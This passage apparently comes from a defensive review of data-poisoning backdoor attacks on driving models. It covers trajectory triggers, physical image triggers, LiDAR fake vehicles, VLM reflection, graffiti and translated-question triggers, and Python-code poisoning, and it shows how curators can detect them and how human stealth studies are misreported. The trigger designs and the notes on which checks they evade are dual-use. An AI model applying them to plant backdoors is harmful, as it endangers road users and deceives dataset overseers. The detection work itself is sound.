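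The experiments fit this picture, with some complications. When Messaoud and colleagues used only a car's position as the trigger, at a poisoning rate of 10%, the error on triggered scenes stayed high, with an ADE of 5.6 m for a car in front and 5.9 m for a car behind. They think this is probably because ordinary cars often occupy the same positions. The slow-fast-slow pattern, which they had identified as rare, did better than plain braking at a poisoning rate of 30%. Its ADE on triggered scenes was 2.9 m, compared with 4.1 m for braking, and its clean ADE was 3.8 m, compared with 5.2 m. But the slow-fast-slow pattern was identical every time, while the braking varied with the car's initial speed. A fixed pattern is easier to learn whether or not it is rare, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rarity.

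We also can't tell from *IMPOSITION* how much rarity contributed to the attack's success. At a poisoning rate of 5%, hand-designed scenarios had a success rate of 67% against AgentFormer, a prediction model, and optimised ones had 89%. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues associate the optimisation with greater rarity, but it also searches directly for paths that cause large errors, and they don't report how often either kind of scenario occurs in nuScenes.

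An attacker might escape the trade-off by combining elements that are each common. The scenarios in *IMPOSITION* do this, and so does the trigger in which one car copies another. Messaoud and colleagues found that, at a poisoning rate of 10%, the copying trigger barely changed Autobot's errors on clean scenes (at most 5 cm in ADE). The copied path comes from a real car, so it passes any test applied to one car alone, and counts of single manoeuvres would look nearly normal.

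A curator then has to count combinations. If the curator distinguishes 20 manoeuvres and 10 positions relative to the target vehicle, there are 200 patterns for one car and 19,900 pairs of patterns for two. Some pairs will be over-represented by chance, but at a poisoning rate of 5% the attacker's pair appears in about 1,600 nuScenes scenes, far more than chance would produce for a rare pair. At 0.1% it would appear in about 32 and be much harder to separate from coincidences.

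The curator also has to describe the patterns in a form that a computer can count. Chen and colleagues specify the trigger manoeuvres for their attack in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing, and score candidate paths by how well they satisfy the specification. A curator could write similar rules, such as "one car overtakes on the left while another overtakes on the right", and count the scenes that satisfy them in the suspect data and in a trusted dataset. This method would miss any pattern that nobody had written a rule for.

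The labels may be easier to count than the triggers, because the attacker needs the same false response repeatedly. Messaoud and colleagues say that their braking response never occurs in the clean data. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the nuScenes training set would therefore contain about 1,600 labels of a kind it otherwise lacks, and grouping similar future paths can bring them to a curator's attention. The off-road check missed this attack entirely, but counting the ways cars stop and comparing the result with trusted data might well have found it.

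## Checking that camera images and LiDAR scans look unaltered

The paths in a trajectory dataset come from recordings by cameras and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points. Some attackers poison these recordings instead of the paths. They may add a traffic cone to a photograph used to train lane-detection software, or add points to a LiDAR scan. Checks on vehicle motion would not detect either change, so a curator has to test whether the image or scan itself has been altered.

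### Four similarity scores

Papers on image attacks often support a claim of stealth with scores for how little the image has changed. The simplest is PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which depends only on the mean squared error (MSE) between the original pixel values $x_i$ and the altered ones $x'_i$. For $N$ values between 0 and 255:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - x'_i)^2, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

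PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a smaller change. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) calculated 24 scores of this general kind for 20 attacks on image classifiers in *Hide and Seek*. One attack, FGSM, moves nearly every pixel value up or down by 8. If every value moved by exactly 8, the MSE would be 64 and the PSNR would be $10\log_{10}(65{,}025/64) = 30.1$ dB. They measured a slightly higher PSNR, 30.42 dB, probably because values already close to 0 or 255 can't always move by the full 8.

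SSIM (structural similarity index) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of the two images in small windows, then averages the results. Identical images score 1, and lower values mean more distortion. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a neural network trained on photographs and measures the distance between the network's internal responses. Despite the word "similarity" in its name, identical images score 0, and an attacker wants a low value.

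FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two sets of images. A network turns each image into a list of features, and the score compares the features' means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ in the two sets:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_1 - \mu_2\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here too, an attacker wants a low value.

The table gives average scores from *Hide and Seek* for six of the attacks.

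| Attack | Change to the image | PSNR (higher is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | slight warping | 33.61 | 0.983 | 0.003 |
| FGSM | faint noise | 30.42 | 0.928 | 0.011 |
| HiddenTrigger | stronger noise | 27.37 | 0.868 | 0.022 |
| BadNets | small black-and-white square | 25.21 | 0.953 | 0.034 |
| Blended | see-through cartoon over the whole picture | 19.78 | 0.898 | 0.007 |
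| Instagram | photo filter | 12.57 | 0.722 | 0.083 |

HiddenTrigger scores better than BadNets on PSNR, but BadNets scores much better on SSIM. The BadNets square leaves about 98.5% of the pixels untouched, so most of the windows that SSIM averages have perfect scores. PSNR is based on squared pixel differences, so the large changes inside the square count heavily. Blended ranks second of the six attacks on LPIPS and fifth on PSNR. By choosing which score to report, authors can therefore often choose which attack looks stealthier.

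An attack may also score well only because the attacker optimised for the metric. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average PSNR of 41.07 dB, an SSIM of 0.9763, an LPIPS of 0.0046 and an FID of 13.281 for its attack on image encoders. These scores are excellent, but the method uses PSNR, SSIM and a perceptual loss to keep the trigger close to the original image.

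### Why the scores don't help a curator much

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS require the clean original image. The attacker has it, but a curator normally receives only the altered image. If the curator did have the original, subtracting it from the altered image would reveal the edit.

PSNR also depends heavily on the size of the image. The white square that Liao and colleagues tested on CULane covers 30 × 30 pixels of a 1,640 × 590 image. The largest possible change would be a white square on a completely black background, which would alter 900 of 967,600 pixels and give

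$$10\log_{10}\frac{967{,}600}{900} = 30.3 \text{ dB}$$

No edit confined to 900 pixels can score lower than that, and the score is about the same as for the faint noise FGSM adds. Because driving images are large, almost any small trigger will get a fairly high PSNR, however strange it looks.

Natural effects that cover the whole picture have a much worse PSNR. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) imitate a reflection by adding a second picture, such as a bus, at 10% to 30% of its brightness. If the second picture's pixel values have a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 60 (invented but ordinary figures), the PSNR at 20% strength would be about 20 dB. That is 10 dB worse than the score for a white square that no reviewer would accept, even though a reviewer might well accept the reflection.

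A curator can calculate FID without the originals by comparing the suspect dataset with a trusted one, but a few poisoned samples barely affect it. If poisoning shifts an image's average features by $\delta$ and affects a share $p$ of the set, the mean moves by $p\delta$ and the first term of FID is $p^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. At a poisoning rate of 5%, this term is 1/400 of its value for a fully poisoned set. The second term usually shrinks at a similar rate. If the FID of 13.281 describes a set made up entirely of triggered images, it would fall to about 0.03, and two samples of clean images usually differ by more than that. Calculating FID separately for each supplier's data would help, because the attacker's share of one supplier's images is larger, but differences in suppliers' cities, cameras and weather can also raise FID.

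### How well the scores match what people notice

Liu, Li and colleagues also asked people to spot the altered images. They then ranked the attacks by score and by how often people noticed them, and compared the two rankings. The table gives the Spearman rank correlations, with signs adjusted so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

| What people could compare the image with | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
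|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Other clean images from the same dataset | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Nothing | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The scores predict fairly well what people notice when they see the original next to the altered image, which makes sense because the scores are also computed by comparing the two. A curator's situation is usually that of the second or third row, where the scores agree only moderately with what people notice. The photo filter has the worst PSNR of all the attacks, yet people without the original flagged it only about a third of the time.

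The type of attack matters even more. For attacks that spread noise over the whole image, the correlations in the second row rise to about 0.8. For patches and changes to the overall appearance, Liu, Li and colleagues found only weak correlations. Most triggers in driving images are cones, mud, reflections or graffiti, which resemble patches and appearance changes more than noise, so a good similarity score is especially weak evidence in driving research. The correlations also compare averages for whole attacks, so even a high one wouldn't show that a given image would go unnoticed.

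### Objects in lane-detection images

A physical trigger is a real object that an attacker can put on the road, so a curator has to judge whether it could have been there. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) claims to poison the training set "stealthily", but the evidence cited in its conclusion is about effectiveness, practicality and resistance to backdoor defences. BadLANE, the attack in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024), uses a shapeless pattern inspired by mud, mainly so that the trigger works from changing viewpoints.

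Besides running the forensic detectors, Liao and colleagues tested stealth by having Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes both images and text, look for visual anomalies in 100 poisoned images. It flagged 6% of the images with cones and 3% of those with mud. They don't report a rate for clean images, so these figures, like the forensic detectors' hit rates, lack a baseline. A cone on a road also isn't very unusual, so the test mainly shows that the object is plausible.

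These tests were run on the images, but the altered labels are probably easier to detect. One version of the attack shifts every labeled lane 60 pixels sideways, another rotates the lanes by 9 degrees, and a third removes them all. The standard accuracy measure counts a lane point as correct only if it is within 20 pixels of the true position. A curator who draws the labels over the image should see lines running beside the paint, or painted lanes with no lines at all. A lane detector trained on trusted data could automate this comparison.

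The triggers may also be too similar to one another. To make the backdoor reliable, Liao and colleagues keep each new trigger within an LPIPS distance of 0.15 of their earlier triggers and more than 0.15 from natural patterns that resemble it. A curator could therefore search for small patches that closely match each other across many images. Counting the images that contain each pattern would also work. Liao and colleagues found no mud-like textures in the clean data and cone-like shapes in only 129 images. Their 1% poisoning rate corresponds to 177 images, so a 10% rate would be about 1,770. If the 129 images come from the same training set, poisoning 10% of it with cone triggers would increase the number of images containing cones roughly fifteenfold.

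Perspective allows another check. On a flat road, the real height of an object is

$$\text{height} = \text{camera height} \times \frac{\text{object's height in pixels}}{\text{pixels from the horizon down to its base}}$$

Liao and colleagues generate each trigger inside a 40 × 40 pixel mask. If the camera is 1.5 m above the road, a cone that fills the mask would be 1 m tall in real life if its base is 60 pixels below the horizon, but only 25 cm tall if its base is 240 pixels below. Real cones come in a few standard sizes, so a set of cones whose real height seems to shrink as they get closer to the camera would suggest editing. Nobody seems to have tried this check on their images.

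### Reflections and graffiti in vision-language driving models

Some recent driving systems use vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about camera images. Their training samples contain images, questions and answers, and an attacker may have to alter all three.

Liu, Wang and colleagues added reflections to 10% of the training images in DriveLM, a set of driving scenes with questions and answers. They say the altered images appear normal, and they chose people, vehicles and birds as the reflected objects because a windscreen might reflect them. But DriveLM's images come from nuScenes, whose cameras are mounted outside on the car's roof, so there is no windscreen in front of the lens to cause such reflections. A wet lens or a shop window could produce something similar.

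The poisoning is much easier to detect in the text than in the images. Each poisoned answer begins with either a fake notice that the model needs an update or a promise of a funny story, to slow the model down. A curator who searched a large dataset for repeated openings would find thousands of them, regardless of how the images looked.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, use an image generator to paint graffiti on walls and other surfaces away from vehicles and pedestrians. They claim that people can't distinguish the result from ordinary street scenery because the generator matches the lighting and texture. This is a good reason to expect realistic graffiti, but it doesn't measure whether people can tell the difference.

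The second part of their trigger is a question translated out of English, for example into Chinese. Wang, Liang and colleagues explain that the translation works as a trigger because such questions are rare in the training data. That rarity also makes the trigger easier to find, as it does with rare manoeuvres. At their highest poisoning rate, 10% of the samples in a mostly English dataset would contain a translated question, and a simple language filter would pick them out.

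### Impossible points in a LiDAR scan

A LiDAR scan has a stricter geometry than a photograph. The sensor sends out laser beams at fixed angles, and each beam normally stops at the first solid surface it meets. Added or moved points can lie at angles the sensor doesn't scan, or behind a surface that would normally have blocked the beam.

In *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained a detector to miss any car with a certain object on its roof, such as an exercise ball. Their basic attack adds the object to scans of real cars and deletes the cars' bounding boxes, the labels that mark where each vehicle is. They concede that this attack is easy to spot because a clearly visible car has no box.

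The stealthier version of the attack leaves the real cars and boxes unchanged. The attacker starts with the points from a real car and shifts each one until the cluster no longer looks like a car to a person but still produces similar features inside the detector. The attacker then puts the trigger on several copies of this fake vehicle and places them where the surrounding points are about equally dense. At a poisoning rate of 14%, the detector missed 75% of triggered cars, compared with 92% for the basic attack.

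One study measured stealth by showing 50 people scans containing 213 fake vehicles and asking them to identify all the vehicles. Participants recognised the fakes in only 13.5% of observations. But the fakes were designed not to look like vehicles, so the result mainly confirms that the design worked. A participant who thought a cluster of points looked bizarre, but not like a car, would have counted as fooled. Asking whether any part of the scan looked unnatural would have been a better test.

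A program could check whether each LiDAR point lies at an angle where the sensor has a beam, which people can't easily see. The scans come from KITTI, a driving dataset recorded with a 64-beam LiDAR whose beams are about 0.4 degrees apart vertically. At 20 m, neighbouring beams are about 14 cm apart, so moving a point up by 5 cm puts it roughly a third of the way to the next beam. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues simulate laser beams to generate the points of the trigger object, but they describe no such step for the fake vehicles, so many of the shifted points probably lie between beams. The check needs some tolerance, because measurement error and corrections for the car's own movement also shift points slightly.

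Solid objects also cast a shadow in which the sensor records nothing. For a sensor at height $H$ and an object of height $h$ at distance $d$, the shadow on flat ground has length

$$L = \frac{d\,h}{H - h}$$

An object 1.2 m tall and 10 m from a LiDAR sensor mounted 1.8 m above the ground should hide the 20 m of road behind it. If the scan has ground points in that stretch, the laser would have had to pass through the object. The attack replaces the points in the space that the fake vehicle occupies, but the paper doesn't mention removing points behind it. However, if the fake vehicle replaces a dense bush, the bush may already have blocked the laser from a similar area.

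The copies are another weakness, because measurement noise makes it practically impossible for two real objects to produce identical arrangements of points. Exact duplicates within one scan would therefore be strong evidence of editing, though an attacker could avoid them by adding different noise to each copy. The paper includes none of these three checks. An attacker who simulated the laser beams for the whole edited scene could probably pass all of them.

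### Agreement between sensors and between frames

Altering several sensors' data to match is even harder than altering one sensor's data consistently. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest combining LiDAR with cameras or radar as a defence during driving, since a camera may still show a vehicle that the LiDAR software has missed. A curator can apply the same idea to training data by projecting the LiDAR points onto the camera image. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' fake vehicles would then appear as clusters of points with no matching shape in the image.

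LiDAR scans can also help reveal some triggers added to camera images. With KITTI's LiDAR, a traffic cone 70 cm tall and 20 m away should produce about fifteen points, so a cone in the image is suspicious if the scan shows only bare road there. Mud, graffiti and reflections have almost no depth and may leave no clear trace in the scan. The cameras and LiDAR must also be accurately synchronised, because a delay of 50 milliseconds displaces a car by a metre if it is moving at 20 m/s relative to the sensors. The check is impossible for datasets such as CULane and TuSimple, which contain only camera images.

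Neighbouring frames can replace the second sensor in those cases. A car travelling at 10 m/s moves 1 m between frames at 10 Hz, so a cone 20 m ahead should be visible in the frames before and after, at slightly different sizes. TuSimple supplies each labelled image with the 19 frames that precede it. If an attacker edits only the labelled image, the cone appears suddenly in that frame, much as the delivery rider in *BadDreamer* vanishes between two frames. The attacker could edit every frame, but an image generator that processes them one at a time may draw a slightly different cone in each.

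The curator can check graffiti by comparing frames and overlapping camera views, because real graffiti should stay on the wall throughout a 20-second recording and appear in every view that covers it. Reflections are harder to judge, since real ones come and go quickly. No one seems to have published tests of agreement between sensors or frames on poisoned driving data, so the false alarm rates of these checks are unknown.

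An attacker can avoid all the checks for altered images and scans by staging the scene. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes an attack called BadVLMDriver in which the triggers are physical items, such as signs, recorded by the car's cameras. If an attacker collects training data in the same way, the object is real, the data from every sensor are consistent, and there is no clean original to compare with using PSNR or SSIM. The curator can still check whether the labels are correct and whether the object appears suspiciously often.

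## Testing samples on human reviewers

Automatic checks catch only faults that someone has written a rule for. A person watching a traffic scene may notice that a car brakes for no reason, or that two cars move strangely alike, without looking for either. A claim that poisoned scenes look normal therefore needs a test with people. Neither Messaoud and colleagues nor Pourkeshavarz and colleagues report such a test for their trajectory attacks, so the methods have to come from studies of poisoned images and code.

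### How to run the test

Researchers mix poisoned samples with clean ones, show them in random order to reviewers who don't know which is which, and compare how often the reviewers flag each kind.

The reviewers should resemble the people who would check the data in practice. For driving scenes, these are annotators or engineers who work with recorded traffic. For *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues recruited senior and graduate computer science students at three institutions to stand in for system administrators and users of machine learning. They had first tried Amazon Mechanical Turk, paying $0.50 per questionnaire to workers with approval rates above 95%. Each questionnaire included two pairs of identical images and two pairs of completely different ones as a check. Across 200 questionnaires, the workers called about half of the identical pairs and about half of the completely different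 pairs "different", so they were practically answering at random.

If reviewers answer at random, any attack looks perfectly stealthy. Without the check pairs, a researcher could have concluded from those 200 questionnaires that nobody can see the alterations. Every test therefore needs a few samples with an obvious fault, such as a car that jumps 40 m sideways. It also needs a rule, set before the test begins, for dropping reviewers who miss them.

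Researchers then brief the reviewers, ideally with practice scenes and feedback. How much they tell reviewers about the attack can change the result a lot, so they should publish the exact wording of the briefing.

Reviewers should see what the curator would see. A still plot of the paths hides the timing, so reviewers of trajectory data need an animated overhead view with the map and the label, since a false right turn exists only in the label. Camera video could completely change the outcome, because an attacker who edits only the trajectories leaves the video unchanged, and anyone who plays it can see the target vehicle drive straight on while its label shows a right turn. Many curators won't have the video or the time to watch it, so it makes sense to test reviewers both with and without it.

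The poisoned scenes should be sampled at random from those used to train the backdoored model, since hand-picked ones will look better than average. The clean scenes should include some braking and some right turns, or reviewers will soon learn to treat these manoeuvres as signs of poisoning. Harmlessly edited control scenes can go into the same mix. No reviewer should see both a poisoned scene and its clean original. Each reviewer should see the scenes in a different random order, so that practice and tiredness don't always affect the same scenes.

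For each scene, the researchers record a yes-or-no answer, the reviewer's confidence, the time taken and a short reason. The reason helps show whether a reviewer who flagged a poisoned scene detected the poisoning or flagged it by luck, for example because of a tracking glitch in an unrelated car.

### Sorting clean images from poisoned ones

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) tested an attack on image classifiers that uses a slight warp of the whole picture as its trigger. Nguyen and Tran took 25 photographs of traffic signs, made a poisoned copy of each, and mixed them with the originals. Forty people learned how the attack works, then judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine. They missed 38.6% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 17.4% of the clean ones. Nguyen and Tran repeated the test with four older attacks and collected 2,000 answers per attack.

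In the WaNet test, people flagged 61.4% of the poisoned images and 17.4% of the clean ones, so they could often tell the difference. The WaNet paper concludes that people can't detect the poisoned images, because the 38.6% they missed is not far from the 50% that random selection would give. But a miss rate has no fixed chance level. Someone who flags half the images at random misses 50% of the poisoned ones, and someone who flags a tenth at random misses 90%. Guessing does mean that people flag clean and poisoned images equally often, which in a half-and-half mix makes 50% of all answers wrong, compared with 28% in this test.

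A measure called d′ ("d-prime") combines the two rates:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share $p$ of the distribution below it, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. In this model, each image gives the reviewer some impression of strangeness, and the reviewer flags it if the impression exceeds a personal threshold. Then d′ is the distance between the average impressions from poisoned and clean images, in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the reviewer can't tell the two kinds apart. A reviewer with a lower threshold flags more images of both kinds, but d′ stays the same.

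For WaNet, d′ is $0.29 - (-0.94) = 1.23$. If impressions of clean and poisoned images vary equally, the area under the ROC curve is 0.81, the share of a standard normal distribution below $d'/\sqrt{2}$. The table gives d′ for all five attacks, calculated from Nguyen and Tran's rates.

| Attack | Poisoned images missed | Clean images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet (slight warp) | 38.6% | 17.4% | 1.23 |
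| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 2.91 |
| ReFool (reflection) | 2.3% | 13.1% | 3.12 |
| Blended (second picture mixed in) | 1.4% | 10.1% | 3.47 |
| SIG (stripes) | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3.87 |

SIG is the least stealthy attack by d′, even though reviewers missed its poisoned images slightly more often than those of ReFool and Blended, because reviewers of the SIG images rarely flagged a clean one by mistake. WaNet is much stealthier than the others on both measures, but with a d′ of 1.23 it is still far from undetectable.

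The test may even have made WaNet's poisoned images easier to detect than they would be in practice. Each one appeared in the same set of 50 as its clean original, so an attentive participant could compare the two, which most curators cannot do.

### Picking one image out of five

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) poisoned images that a generator produces to enlarge a small training set (*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*). For each of three datasets, they made 200 groups of one poisoned image and four clean ones, and asked 20 people to pick out the poisoned image in each group. The participants had been told what triggers typically look like. They picked the wrong image in 80.78% of groups for CIFAR-10-S, 80.43% for ImageNet-10-S and 79.45% for Cars.

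These "fooling rates" are about twice WaNet's 38.6%, which might suggest an attack that is twice as stealthy. But a person who picks one image in five at random is wrong 80% of the time, so the two figures have entirely different baselines. They can be compared through d′. With $m$ images in a group, the reviewer is right if the poisoned image seems stranger than all the clean ones, which happens with probability

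$$P(\text{correct}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi(x - d')\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. For five images and a d′ of 1.23, this gives 57%. If WaNet's reviewers had done this task equally well, they would have been wrong about 43% of the time. Xiang and colleagues' average of 80.22% corresponds to a d′ of practically zero.

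That is much stronger evidence of stealth than WaNet's, but it has limitations. Xiang and colleagues call the result "statistically indistinguishable from random guessing" but give no test or confidence interval. The claim is probably right. If each participant judged all 200 groups, there were 4,000 answers per dataset. If those answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.2 percentage points, and all three rates fall within that margin of chance. However, people who weren't paying attention would get the same score, and Xiang and colleagues don't mention including groups with an obvious trigger to check for this. Each person would also have seen 3,000 images across the three datasets, which is enough to cause fatigue.

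The one-in-five task has the advantage that a reviewer's readiness to flag samples can't affect the result. But it differs from the curator's job, because nobody tells a curator that exactly one of the next five samples is poisoned. It would also be slow for driving scenes, since watching five eight-second scenes takes at least 40 seconds.

### Comparing a sample with its original

Some studies show people the original and the altered image side by side. For *MEGATRON* (2024), Gong, Tian and colleagues recruited 50 volunteers aged 20 to 30 and explained their attack on image classifiers to them. The researchers drew 80 poisoned images from four datasets and placed each one to the right of its clean counterpart. The volunteers scored the similarity from 1 ("very different") to 5 ("look exactly the same"). Gong and colleagues report that "the human eyes can hardly discern" the trigger at the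 faintness they chose.

Similarity scores of this kind are hard to interpret because people may well give a 4 to two copies of the same picture, especially after hearing that one contains a hidden trigger. The description of the test mentions no identical pairs, which would show how often this happens. Without them, there is no false alarm rate from which to calculate d′. The poisoned image was also always on the right, so the volunteers knew which picture to suspect.

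Liu, Li and colleagues avoided this problem in the side-by-side part of their study by making about 10% of the pairs identical. They collected 504 responses, each covering 20 pairs. Participants called 75.9% of the altered pairs and 5.23% of the identical pairs different. The median participant finished in 91 seconds, under five seconds per pair.

A side-by-side test that includes identical pairs is a good way to measure how visible a change is, but reviewers can do much worse without the originals. Participants detected the photo filter from the previous section 98.6% of the time when they saw the filtered photo beside the original, and far less often when they didn't. A side-by-side test would be nearly pointless for a trajectory attack, since anyone can see that one car turns right and the other doesn't.

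### Flagging more is not the same as seeing more

Liu, Li and colleagues ran two more versions of their test. In one, which received 512 responses, people saw three clean images from the same dataset and then judged 20 single images. In the other, which received 510, people saw no examples. The table gives the average rates over all the attacks and the d′ calculated from them.

| What participants saw | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | d′ |
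|---|---|---|---|
| The image beside its original | 75.9% | 5.23% | 2.33 |
| The image, after three clean examples | 62.2% | 12.46% | 1.46 |
| The image alone | 67.9% | 23.70% | 1.18 |

People without examples caught more altered images than people with them. Liu, Li and colleagues take this as evidence against the common view that attacks slip past reviewers who don't know the dataset. They also note that the participants without examples were more aggressive and made more false alarms. This seems to explain the whole increase, because these participants had a lower d′, meaning they were worse at telling altered images from clean ones. For WaNet's images, the share that people flagged rose from 17.8% to 32.6% without examples, but d′ stayed at about 0.25.

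These values are approximate, because converting an average rate doesn't give the average d′, and the false alarm rates combine six very different datasets. In MNIST-M, a set of digits on busy coloured backgrounds, people flagged 48.8% of the clean images without examples and 30.3% with them. False alarms on ImageNet's photographs stayed below 5.5% in every version of the test. Poisoned samples are harder to spot when the clean data already looks odd, which would probably also be true of recorded traffic with many tracking errors. Reviewers of driving scenes should therefore first see some ordinary clean scenes, including their glitches.

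### Why an F1 score says little

Some papers summarise a human test with the F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

The paper on CAT, another backdoor attack, reports F1 scores of 0.674, 0.340 and 0.061 for a test that mixed 30 poisoned samples with 30 clean ones. The highest score is only slightly above what a reviewer would get by flagging all 60 samples without looking at them, since 30 hits, 30 false alarms and no misses give an F1 score of $60/90 = 0.667$.

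With so few samples, it is possible to work backwards from the scores. If each belongs to one reviewer who judged all 60 samples, only these counts fit:

| F1 score | Poisoned samples flagged (of 30) | Clean samples flagged (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.674 | 30, or 29 | 29, or 27 |
| 0.340 | 8, or 9 | 9, or 14 |
| 0.061 | 1 | 2 |

The reviewer with the highest score flagged nearly every sample, and the one with the lowest flagged almost none. None of the three could tell poisoned samples from clean ones to any useful degree, so the elevenfold difference between the highest and lowest scores reflects only how readily they flagged samples. These results are better evidence of CAT's stealth than its score of 0.674 suggests.

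The F1 score also depends on the share of samples that are poisoned. Flagging every sample would score 0.667 if half were poisoned, but only 0.095 if 5% were. Publishing the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correctly passed clean samples) for every reviewer avoids all of these problems.

### When poisoned samples are rare

In most of these tests, reviewers saw a poisoned sample every few seconds. In a real dataset, they might go through twenty or a hundred clean scenes before reaching a poisoned one. Psychologists have found that people searching for targets, such as weapons in luggage, miss a larger share of them when the targets are rare, partly because they get used to answering "no".

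The model behind d′ shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a reviewer wants to make as few errors as possible. If a share $p$ of the scenes is poisoned, the best threshold lies

$$\frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

standard deviations above the midpoint between the two average impressions. With a d′ of 1.23 and half the scenes poisoned, the threshold is at the midpoint, and the reviewer catches 73% of the poisoned scenes with a false alarm rate of 27%. With 5% poisoned, the threshold rises by 2.4 standard deviations and the reviewer catches about 4%, with hardly any false alarms. A curator who is hunting for poison should worry more about misses than false alarms, so a real drop would be smaller. But a hit rate from a half-and-half mix clearly can't be carried over to a dataset in which poisoned samples are rare.

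A test on Python code came closer to realistic conditions. Three software engineers, each with at least four years of Python experience, reviewed three sets of 375 functions drawn from training data with 5% poisoning. They knew what data poisoning was but not what the triggers looked like. One attack renamed variables differently in each function, another inserted the same useless statement every time, and a third inserted varying useless statements. On average, the engineers found 4.45% of the functions with renamed variables, 100% of those with the fixed statement and 88.89% of those with varying statements. They spent 126, 44 and 67 minutes on the three sets, respectively.

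The reported false positive rates for the three attacks are 97%, 2% and 16%. The paper defines this rate as the share of normal samples that participants wrongly flagged, but the numbers fit the share of flagged samples that were normal. The individual hit rates imply 15 poisoned functions per set. One engineer found one of the 15 with renamed variables and had a "false positive rate" of 95%, which fits someone who flagged 20 functions, 19 of them clean. On this reading, the engineer flagged 1 of 15 poisoned functions (7%) and 19 of 360 clean ones (5%), and d′ is about 0.1. The renaming attack was therefore very well hidden from these three people, but the published rate wrongly suggests that they flagged nearly every clean function.

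For the fixed statement, one engineer flagged all 15 poisoned samples, which makes d′ infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of flagged samples and 1 to the total, for both poisoned and clean samples. With one false alarm, that gives a d′ of 4.5.

The engineers' comments are as useful as the rates. One recognised exception-handling code he had seen before, then used his editor's search function to find every copy. With the varying statement, searching didn't help, and another engineer had to reread the code. With the renamed variables, one of them eventually resorted to flagging messy functions. A test that shows samples one at a time, without letting people go back, would not have revealed any of this. Curators of driving data can also search, so once they notice one strange braking manoeuvre, they may quickly find the rest. At least part of a human test should let people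 browse a whole batch.

### Warned and unwarned reviewers

Reviewers in all these studies knew that something might be wrong with the samples, but some were told more than others. Nguyen and Tran explained exactly how their attack works, whereas Liu, Li and colleagues asked people only whether an image looked benign or suspicious. For WaNet's images, d′ was 1.23 in Nguyen and Tran's study and about 0.25 in the other study when participants had no originals. Telling people what to look for may explain much of that gap, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the studies used different datasets and only Nguyen and Tran's participants had the clean originals mixed in.

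Annotators at work usually haven't been warned that the data might be poisoned. To reproduce this, researchers can ask people to check scenes for ordinary recording errors, give them a button for reporting anything odd, and explain the real purpose afterwards. This takes a separate group of people, because anyone who has already been told about the poisoning can't be tested without warning.

Unwarned reviewers test whether an attack would get through routine annotation, and reviewers who have studied the trigger test whether it would survive a deliberate search. A stealth claim is much stronger if both groups miss the poisoned samples. If an attack fools only people who weren't looking for it, a one-page warning to the annotators might be enough to stop it.

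### How precise the results are

Nguyen and Tran's miss rate of 38.6% is based on 1,000 answers about poisoned images. The 95% confidence interval would be about 3 percentage points either way if the answers were independent, but all 40 people judged the same 25 poisoned images. If a few of those images had an obviously bent edge, nearly everyone would catch them, and another 25 images could give quite a different rate. Nguyen and Tran mention two such images, one with a circular sign that isn't quite round.

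A standard correction divides the number of answers by

$$1 + (k_s - 1)\rho_s + (k_r - 1)\rho_r$$

where $k_s$ is the number of answers per sample, $k_r$ is the number per reviewer, and $\rho_s$ and $\rho_r$ are the correlations between answers about the same sample and between answers from the same reviewer. The correlations have to come from the data. With invented but reasonable values of 0.2 and 0.05, the divisor for Nguyen and Tran's test is $1 + 39 \times 0.2 + 24 \times 0.05 = 10$. The 1,000 answers are then worth 100 independent ones, and the interval grows to 9.5 points either way.

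Most of that divisor comes from reusing the same images 40 times. Adding scenes is usually easier than adding reviewers, because the same reviewers can just as easily look at different scenes.

A more basic problem is that small studies can't give precise results. An engineer who finds 1 of 15 poisoned functions could have a true hit rate anywhere from 0.2% to 32%. The study of Python code reports that times differed significantly between attacks (p < 0.01, rank-sum test). With three people per condition, there are only 20 ways to divide the six measured times into two groups of three, so the smallest two-sided p-value the exact test can give is 0.1. The differences are large and probably real, but three people per condition are too few to establish them at p < 0.01.

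### A study for driving scenes

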